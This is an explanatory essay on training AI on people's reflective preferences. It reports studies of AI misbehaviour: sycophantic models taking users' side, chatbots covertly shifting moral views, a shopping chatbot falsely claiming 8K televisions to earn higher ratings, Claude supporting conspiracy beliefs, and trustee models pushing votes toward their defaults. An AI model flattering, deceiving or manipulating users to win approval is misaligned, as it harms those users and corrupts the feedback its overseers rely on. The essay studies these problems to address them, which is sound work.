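In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) recruited 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements on a clipboard survey, from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). One statement was that governments should forbid large-scale surveillance of email as a way to fight crime and terrorism. When participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a hidden strip of paper had come off, reversing the meaning of two statements. Someone who had strongly agreed with forbidding surveillance now appeared to strongly agree with permitting it.

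Participants corrected only about half of the reversed statements, usually because they thought they had misread the question or ticked the wrong box. About 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of what they had originally said. People with firmer views on a statement were more likely to notice, but they still missed 31% of the reversals where they had chosen 1 or 9, the ends of the scale. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no more likely to notice.

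These people may still have had real opinions. Many moral issues have good arguments on both sides, and someone who favours privacy can still explain why a government might want to read emails. People also have good reason to trust a form in their own handwriting, which is why the result matters for an AI that keeps a record of its user's preferences. If the app told the commuter, "You said you wanted less political news," they might agree and give a sensible reason even if they had asked for more.

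Accepting a false record may not change what someone wants for long. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) asked people which of two faces was more attractive and sometimes presented the rejected face as the one they had picked. Later the same day, participants preferred their original choice by a smaller margin than usual. About two weeks later, the effect had vanished among the 25 people who rated the faces again. The sample was small and faces matter less than moral views, but the result suggests an app should wait before treating agreement with its records as confirmation.

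Hall and colleagues raise the possibility that people's judgements about their own attitudes, such as how certain they are, could be reversed in the same way, but they didn't test this. A researcher could test it by swapping people's answers about which articles they would ideally read and counting how many people notice.

### When the AI changes the answer

Unlike a paper survey, an AI can talk to people about their answers. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed eight of them with chatbots. For four of these, the chatbot had instructions to shift the person's judgement, sometimes towards a stricter view and sometimes towards a more lenient one. A control chatbot discussed the other four.

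People's judgements moved in the intended direction after the persuasive conversations and didn't change after the others. The shifts were large, between 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations, and two weeks later they had grown to between 1.0 and 2.1. If people had only been agreeing out of politeness, the effect should have faded. Their views on punishment did not shift. Participants rated the two chatbots equally likable and convincing, and were unaware that one was trying to persuade them. The sample was small.

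A chatbot may change people's minds without being instructed to. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports experiments with chatbots that had a built-in moral outlook. In one experiment with 274 people, some used a deontological chatbot, which put duties and rules first, and others used a utilitarian one, which put the best overall consequences first. Compared with a control group, people who used the deontological chatbot became more deontological and less utilitarian, by about three quarters of a standard deviation each. The utilitarian chatbot made people more utilitarian by 0.67 standard deviations but left their deontological views about the same.

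The researchers gave these chatbots their outlooks on purpose, and an ordinary assistant may have a weaker influence. But ordinary assistants aren't neutral either. The language models that voted as trustees for invented Americans, for example, ended up close to their own default positions. If an assistant with a default position helps people reflect and then records their conclusions, those conclusions may be closer to its position than people's views were beforehand.

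Small biases can also grow as they pass between people and machines. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot asked people whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their answers gave that answer 65% of the time. New participants, who had shown no lasting bias, then judged each group before seeing the network's answer. Over the following rounds, the share of their initial answers that were "more sad" rose from 51% to 61%. People who saw other people's answers instead didn't become more biased.

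The researchers traced the network's exaggeration to noise. When they trained it on accurate answers with a 3-point slant towards sadness, it reproduced the slant without exaggerating it. When they trained it on random answers with the same slant, it classified every group as sad, because the slant was the only pattern in the data. Noisy answers can therefore make a model less accurate and also lead it to turn a slight bias into a strong one, which people may then learn from the model. Modern assistants are very different from this network, and judging faces is very different from deciding what one ought to want, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

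An AI's influence can still lead to a real change of mind. If a chatbot persuades the commuter with a good argument that gossip does no harm, that change could be legitimate, so it isn't enough to ask whether the AI caused it. A better test is whether the person would still stand by their new view if they knew how they had come to hold it. The participants in the persuasion experiment couldn't have applied this test while they were unaware of the chatbot's purpose.

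### From kidneys to wanting to want

Almost all of these studies asked people to judge other people or imaginary dilemmas. The commuter's wish to want the budget report is a judgement about their own preferences, which may be more or less stable.

People's judgements about what to correct in themselves may be more stable than their judgements about who should get a kidney, because they have lived with their own habits for years and few have ever thought about kidney allocation. Many second-order preferences may also resemble the easy choices, on which people almost never wavered. For example, someone who wishes they didn't lose their temper with their children will probably say so every time they are asked.

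On the other hand, people rarely have to put such wishes into words, so they may make up an answer on the spot. The gap between actual and ideal preferences is also harder to measure than either alone, because it combines the errors in both answers. If each answer on a 100-point scale typically varies by 10 points from day to day, independently of the other, the gap will vary by √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points. A gap of five points on one article would be almost no evidence about that person, though an average over many articles could still be reliable. The gap would vary less if a good mood raised both answers together.

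Khambatta and colleagues asked people about their actual and ideal preferences only once, so their results can't show how much the answers vary over time. The studies that come closest to repeated measures of second-order preferences had mixed results. Most people in the phone experiment kept their limits to the end, which suggests a lasting wish for restraint, although some may just have left their settings alone. The gym members who accepted contracts both to go more and to go less can't have been expressing a settled wish each time. Two other studies followed people over time but didn't measure whether their second-order preferences lasted. Hudson and Fraley tracked changes in people's traits, and the students who repeated their retirement decisions were choosing between investments.

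Second-order judgements probably contain some noise and depend somewhat on wording, since every other kind of judgement described here does. But we can't assume that the rate is also 6% to 20%. That range comes from six pairs of kidney patients, chosen partly because people disagreed about them to different degrees. Even another set of kidney patients would have given a different range. The influence of chatbots may carry over more easily to second-order judgements, because someone who asks an AI for help deciding what to want is inviting it to comment on that question.

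People who left conflicts between axioms and their own choices unresolved may not have had a settled view. Asking them repeatedly would still produce a majority answer, and a model trained on that answer would treat it as what they wanted.

A direct test wouldn't be hard to run. Once a week for a month, researchers could ask people how much they would ideally want to read the same 40 articles. If someone's answers went back and forth, that would suggest noise, whereas a single lasting change would suggest a real change of mind. Giving half of the participants a differently worded question would show how much the wording mattered. Letting some participants discuss their reading habits with an AI in the second week would show how much the conversation affected their later answers.

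## Can an AI be trained on what people endorse on reflection?

To some extent it can. Developers can train a model on judgements people give after seeing the consequences or talking a question through, and in small experiments this worked better than using their first reactions. But none checked whether people still approved months later, and in most of the methods an AI helps form the judgement it then has to match.

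### What a quick rating misses

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They then often show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. A second model, called a preference model, learns from these comparisons to score any answer, much as the kidney researchers turned choices between patients into a score for each type of patient. The developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. This makes people's comparisons the training target, the data or standard that a model is rewarded for matching. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies now also train on examples that AIs write from a list of principles, but that human feedback still plays a central role. The person giving the feedback has usually only just read the answer, so they don't yet know whether the advice will work or whether they will later be glad they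 took it.

Flattery exploits this. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven AI models, since superseded, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average.

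The researchers then asked 800 Americans to discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Half got a chatbot that approved of what they had done, and half got one that disapproved. On a seven-point scale, those who got approval were about one point more convinced that they had been right and half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated the chatbot's answers more highly, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. In another experiment, telling people that advice came from an AI rather than a human lowered their opinion of the advice but did not reduce its effect on them.

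This shows that people give higher ratings to a chatbot that agrees with them. It doesn't quite show that they would reject the flattery on reflection, because nobody asked them again later, and the forum's verdict came from other people. There was also no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from dislike of being criticized. Still, participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair". Someone who values advice because they think it is impartial would presumably value it less on learning that the chatbot was instructed to approve.

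Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, using a tool that summarizes conversations without showing them to the researchers. In about 50 cases, users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many regretted it immediately. Some wrote "It wasn't me" or said they should have listened to their own intuition. By their own account, these users no longer endorsed what they had approved of at the time.

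In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the researchers looked for signs that Claude might be distorting someone's beliefs, making moral judgements for them or taking over personal decisions. Users gave conversations with these signs a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers also found that a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the answers that carried more of this risk.

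These cases are rare. Severe distortion of beliefs, the most common severe problem, was possible in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Sharma and colleagues also accept that high ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else, in which case the ratings might be accurate. Regret is also an unreliable signal. In another group of about 50 cases, users had come to believe conspiracy theories or other falsehoods that Claude had supported, and had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. Most expressed no regret, because they still believed the falsehoods.

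### Rating advice after seeing the outcome

One remedy is to ask people for their ratings later, after they have seen the consequences. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates them.

Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution, but only the shop's chatbot can see the features of the three televisions available. In training, another language model plays the shopper. It questions the chatbot, decides whether to buy, and learns whether the purchase meets the requirement. It then judges which of two conversations served it better. For comparison, the researchers trained a second chatbot on judgements made before the simulated shopper learned the outcome.

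In one example, none of the televisions had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate judgements said that two of them did, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did. The misled shopper is probably happier at the end of the conversation. A rating given then depends on what the shopper expects, so the chatbot can improve it by raising expectations. A hindsight rating depends on a simulated outcome, which the chatbot's promises can't change. The simulation may contain mistakes, but exaggerating doesn't improve the rating as long as those mistakes are unrelated to what the chatbot told the shopper.

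Liang and colleagues then gave 200 people a shopping requirement and tested the chatbots on them. They scored each result by how much it benefited the shopper. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying something unsuitable scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid, so someone who spent $800 when $600 would have been enough scored 0.75.

| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate judgements | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
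|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most to anyone who trains models on quick ratings, because shoppers were about equally satisfied with both chatbots until they learned what they had bought.

The method corrects only false beliefs about what will happen, though. The researchers had told participants what to want, so participants didn't have to decide whether 8K resolution was worth wanting. A commuter who sees a simulation of the next month's gossip might be satisfied with it and still wish to be someone who reads about the city budget. A television's features are also much easier to simulate than the effects of an angry letter to a sister. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that situations with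 several stages will need more elaborate simulations.

### Talking a view through first

Khambatta and colleagues trained their recommendation model on people's answers to a single question about what they would ideally read. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) tried to help people work out their views before training a model on them.

In the first study, 21 people from the University of Waterloo used a simple simulated orchard, in which a computer-controlled character picks apples near other characters' plots. Each person defined what it meant for the character to behave respectfully. They commented on a few varied examples, and a language model then guessed which features they were relying on and suggested others they might have overlooked. If this changed their mind, they could comment again.

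Next, the system asked about the example it was least sure of. It measured its uncertainty as

*uncertainty* = 1 − |*p*(respectful) − *p*(disrespectful)|

so an example it rated 55% likely to be respectful and 45% likely to be disrespectful had an uncertainty of 0.9, and one it rated 95% and 5% had an uncertainty of 0.1. Finally, a language model read the whole conversation and used it to judge new examples. Its verdicts could then serve as the reward for training the character.

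Participants labelled 50 examples themselves to test the verdicts. The system agreed with their labels 68% of the time, adjusted for one label being more common than the other, compared with 59% for a version that collected comments on examples but skipped the reflective part. In a second study, where nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident, the figures were 65% and 53%.

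People's definitions of respect varied so much that a model trained on everyone's labels together did no better than chance. This is a good argument for giving each person their own reward. The case for dialogue is less clear. In the self-driving study, ordinary neural networks trained on 30 labels from each person reached 79%, compared with 65% for dialogue, though they needed more examples. Blair and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which was already old, so a current model might do better.

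A bigger problem is that the participants labelled the examples after the conversation, and several of them said that the system's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. If the system suggests that picking up litter is respectful, and the person adopts the idea and labels examples accordingly, the system will predict those labels well because it helped produce them. The version without reflection does not have this advantage, so some of the nine-point gain may come from the system's influence on participants, and some from having a longer description of what each person thinks. Collecting labels a week before and a week after the conversation would help separate these explanations.

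### Collecting values that people consider wiser

Another approach is to have people compare values instead of answers. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about how an AI should respond to difficult requests, such as one for advice about abortion. The chatbot turned each person's answers into a short description of a value, written as a list of things to pay attention to when choosing. Participants then read stories about someone who moved from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. The researchers combined these judgments into a "moral graph", which ranks a value higher if many participants thought adopting it made someone wiser.

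About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and about the same share thought the final graph was fair even if their own value did not come out on top. That is impressive for such a divisive topic, but people can be happy with the process without endorsing an AI that acts on the result. They may also consider a change in values wise mainly when it moves towards values they already hold, as the experiments on the true self suggest.

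The same three researchers and many others have since developed the idea in *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which argues that a ranking of preferences mixes values with addictions, fads and social pressure, and leaves out people's reasons. Someone who puts career before family looks the same in such a ranking whether they are ambitious or afraid of disappointing their parents. A list of principles in ordinary language has a different weakness, since it leaves the AI to work out what the words mean.

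Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would record why a person values something and how it relates to their other values. If a user asks about health, for example, an assistant might learn that the user wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples, so it is too early to compare its results with those of the other methods.

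### Choices or instructions?

All these methods need evidence of what someone wants, which can come from their choices or their words. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested which of the two an AI learns more from. 267 Americans chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's choices and another received their instructions. Both then predicted how the person would choose in 13 new but similar pairs.

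The copy given the choices was right 74% of the time, the copy given the instructions was right 71% of the time, and a copy given no information about the person was right 65% of the time. Just two well-selected choices were as useful as the written instructions.

People seem to have had trouble putting their preferences into words. When Claude wrote the instructions based on a person's 13 choices, a copy of Claude that read only those instructions was right 73% of the time. People also didn't know which method suited them. About 46% were easier to predict from their choices and 28% from their own instructions. When asked which the AI should use, people in these two groups picked the better one only 56% of the time, which could be chance.

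The experiment scored both copies against what people chose next, and people can repeat earlier mistakes, so the result doesn't show that choices are closer than instructions to what people endorse. Suppose someone writes "always take the higher average payout" but breaks this rule in 4 of the 13 new choices. The copy with the instructions follows the rule and gets 9 right. If the copy with the earlier choices has picked up the person's habits and correctly predicts 3 of the 4 breaches and 8 of the other 9 choices, it scores higher, with 11 right.

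If the person decides on review that all four breaches were errors, the copy with the instructions gets all 13 of the corrected choices right. The other copy gets only 9, because three of the choices it predicted correctly were errors. This reverses their ranking, although neither copy's predictions have changed. If the person decides instead that the rule was too simple and keeps the four choices, the original scores stand. Experiments on choice axioms found many people who responded in each way, so a prediction score can't settle which copy better reflects what a person endorses on reflection.

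Ellis and Huang asked people to describe how they choose between lotteries, not how they wished they chose, so the written instructions didn't record ideal preferences either. The two kinds of evidence probably differ much more for temptations than for lotteries, and the researchers note that a person's true preferences may then be unclear. A better test would be to show people the cases where the two copies disagreed and ask which prediction they wanted the AI to act on.

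### Weighing long-term interests

Instead of learning what people endorse, an AI could estimate what will be good for them. The trustees in Fulay and colleagues' experiment worked like this. In one version, a language model read the description of an invented voter and gave each possible vote a score from 0 to 100 for how it would affect that person in each of the next six five-year periods. The total for a vote was

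*total* = *u*₀ + *αu*₁ + *α*²*u*₂ + … + *α*⁵*u*₅

where *u*₀ is the score for the first five years and *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. The AI voted for whichever option had the higher total.

Suppose a policy would be hard on someone at first but help them later. Voting for it scores 40, 45, 50, 60, 70 and 75 over six periods, while voting against it scores 50 in each. If *α* is 1, the totals are 340 and 300, and the AI votes for the policy. If *α* is 0.5, the totals are about 89 and 98, and it votes against. The formula makes the weight given to the future visible and easy to change. But the model also supplies all twelve scores, and any bias in them carries over into the vote.

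As described earlier, giving more weight to the long term moved the votes towards the models' default positions. The shift was much larger for some voters than for others. The table shows how often votes matched the model's default on issues where experts have no clear consensus.

| Invented voters | As delegate | As long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
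| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

The trustee would therefore vote against a Republican's predicted views far more often than a Democrat's. The gap between the two roles was generally bigger in larger models, so we can't assume that more capable models will avoid the problem. But the same method also moved the Republican profiles towards expert opinion on subjects such as vaccination and water fluoridation, where agreement rose from 68% to 87%.

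This is the usual objection to paternalism, with the added worry of scale. A parent or doctor who overrules someone for their own good affects a few people, but a slant in a few models that millions rely on could push all those people in the same direction. Fulay and colleagues warn that this could concentrate power in the companies that supply the models.

Never acting as a trustee has drawbacks too. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, point out that a person's existing preferences may result from addiction or discrimination, and that leaving them alone is not always the more respectful choice. Many people with bipolar disorder would agree, at least for their own episodes. But those people had asked for the intervention. Fulay and colleagues similarly recommend telling users when an AI is acting as a trustee. An AI could go further and let users turn that role off.

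In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tries to set a limit of this kind by writing that acceptable forms of reliance are those "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can provide it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve their skills. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

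This is a sensible standard, and in the coding example the user's own words usually settle the question. The emotional example is harder because the user may never have mentioned wanting other support. Claude then has to predict what they would endorse, which makes it a well-intentioned trustee. The regretted messages that Sharma and colleagues found seem to fail the standard, but nobody could have been sure until the users wrote back.

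### Which reflection counts?

Even an AI that could perfectly predict what someone would conclude after reflection would need to know what kind of reflection to predict. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith argues that a person has many possible idealized selves, depending on how the idealization works, and that these selves may want different things. There may then be no further fact about which one is the authority on what the person should do now. Carlsmith thinks imagining such selves can still be useful, but that at some point people have to decide for themselves which to listen to.

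The methods in this section could easily disagree about the commuter. A simulation of the next month might favour gossip, because it showed that the budget reports bored the commuter and the gossip cheered them up. A conversation about being a good citizen might favour the budget reports. A vote on which values are wiser might favour putting the phone away and looking out of the window. The commuter would, in some sense, have endorsed each of these preferences on reflection.

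One reply is that the choice of reflection procedure matters only when the procedures disagree. Someone who loses their temper with their children would probably wish to be calmer after almost any kind of reflection. An AI could use several procedures, act on a correction when they agree on it, and ask the person when they don't. This seems to me the most practical answer, but nobody knows how often the procedures would agree. If they rarely agreed, the AI would have to ask so often that people would stop reading the questions.

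The choice also can't simply be left to the user, because someone has to decide which options to offer. Edelman and colleagues similarly argue that cleaning up preferences takes judgements that aren't in the preferences themselves, such as what counts as full information or which circumstances make a choice unreliable. Even asking questions takes judgement. A researcher has to choose among endless possible comparisons, and to find out whether a person values integrity, must already have some idea of what integrity involves. Edelman and colleagues' own proposal also depends on such a judgement, since a designer has to distinguish real values from mere tastes or fads.

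But developers who avoid idealization are also making a choice. Kanwal and Tran describe work by Micah Carroll and colleagues on how different training methods favour different moments in a person's life. A model that copies people's past behaviour favours the preferences they had then. A model trained on ratings favours what they think just after a conversation, and a recommendation algorithm favours what grabs their attention now. Ellis and Huang found another such choice, which no user had made and most would not know about. When they gave an AI both a person's instructions and their past choices, and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time. The researchers suggest that the difference comes from how the two companies train their models.

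So the objection is a reason for developers to state which procedure they use and to check whether a different one would have made the AI behave differently, but not a reason to return to quick ratings.

### Approval that the AI has produced

A system rewarded for people's approval can earn it by doing things they approve of or by changing them until they approve of what it does. Kanwal and Tran describe this problem mathematically by treating a person's preferences as changing over time, partly in response to the AI. One of their requirements is reflective endorsement, which means that the person shouldn't be too dissatisfied when they look back on what happened. But they judge it by the preferences they have at the end, which the AI has helped to shape.

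Cheng and colleagues' experiment shows how this could happen without any plan to manipulate. The flattering chatbot made people more certain that they had been right. If asked afterward whether siding with them was good advice, they would have had more reason to say yes than before the conversation.

Asking people for feedback after they have seen the outcome doesn't fully solve the problem. Liang and colleagues' theory assumes that the shopper's underlying preferences stay the same, so the chatbot can no longer gain from a false promise. But it could still gain by persuading the shopper that they never really needed 8K resolution. The shopper would then buy an ordinary television, see exactly what they had bought, and be satisfied.

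Kanwal and Tran therefore add a limit on influence. They compare a person's expected preferences with the AI to their expected preferences under some baseline, such as a version that interferes as little as possible. The differences, added up over time, must stay within a budget *B*:

*difference*₀ + *difference*₁ + … + *difference*_T ≤ *B*

Suppose the commuter's desire for gossip would have stayed at 50 on a 100-point scale, but with the app it rises to 53, 56, 59 and 62 over four weeks. The differences are 3, 6, 9 and 12, which add up to 30. If the total may not exceed 20, the app breaks the limit in the fourth week, even if the commuter is delighted with it.

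The arithmetic is easy, but measuring the app's effect is hard because nobody can observe what the same commuter would have wanted without it. A company could estimate the average effect by switching a feature off for a random group of users, but choosing the baseline and the budget would still be a moral decision. For an AI tutor, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing it with a human tutor, because a tutor who changed nothing about a student's interests would be a poor one.

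The limit also treats every kind of influence equally, so a good argument that makes someone less prejudiced counts as much as a manipulative one that makes them more prejudiced. Kanwal and Tran partly address this by also requiring that an AI not make people's factual beliefs less accurate. That would cover the users who were content with their conspiracy theories, but not a change in values that involved no factual mistake. They deliberately leave moral disagreement out of this requirement. They present all this as a sketch, without an experiment.

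Some precautions don't depend on the mathematics. Before the AI can influence them, people can say which changes in themselves they would welcome. Someone other than the AI can later ask them whether they are happy with how they have changed, and explain what the AI did. Developers can also randomly assign people to reflect with different assistants. If each group ended up endorsing its assistant's default views, their approval would be poor evidence of what they wanted.
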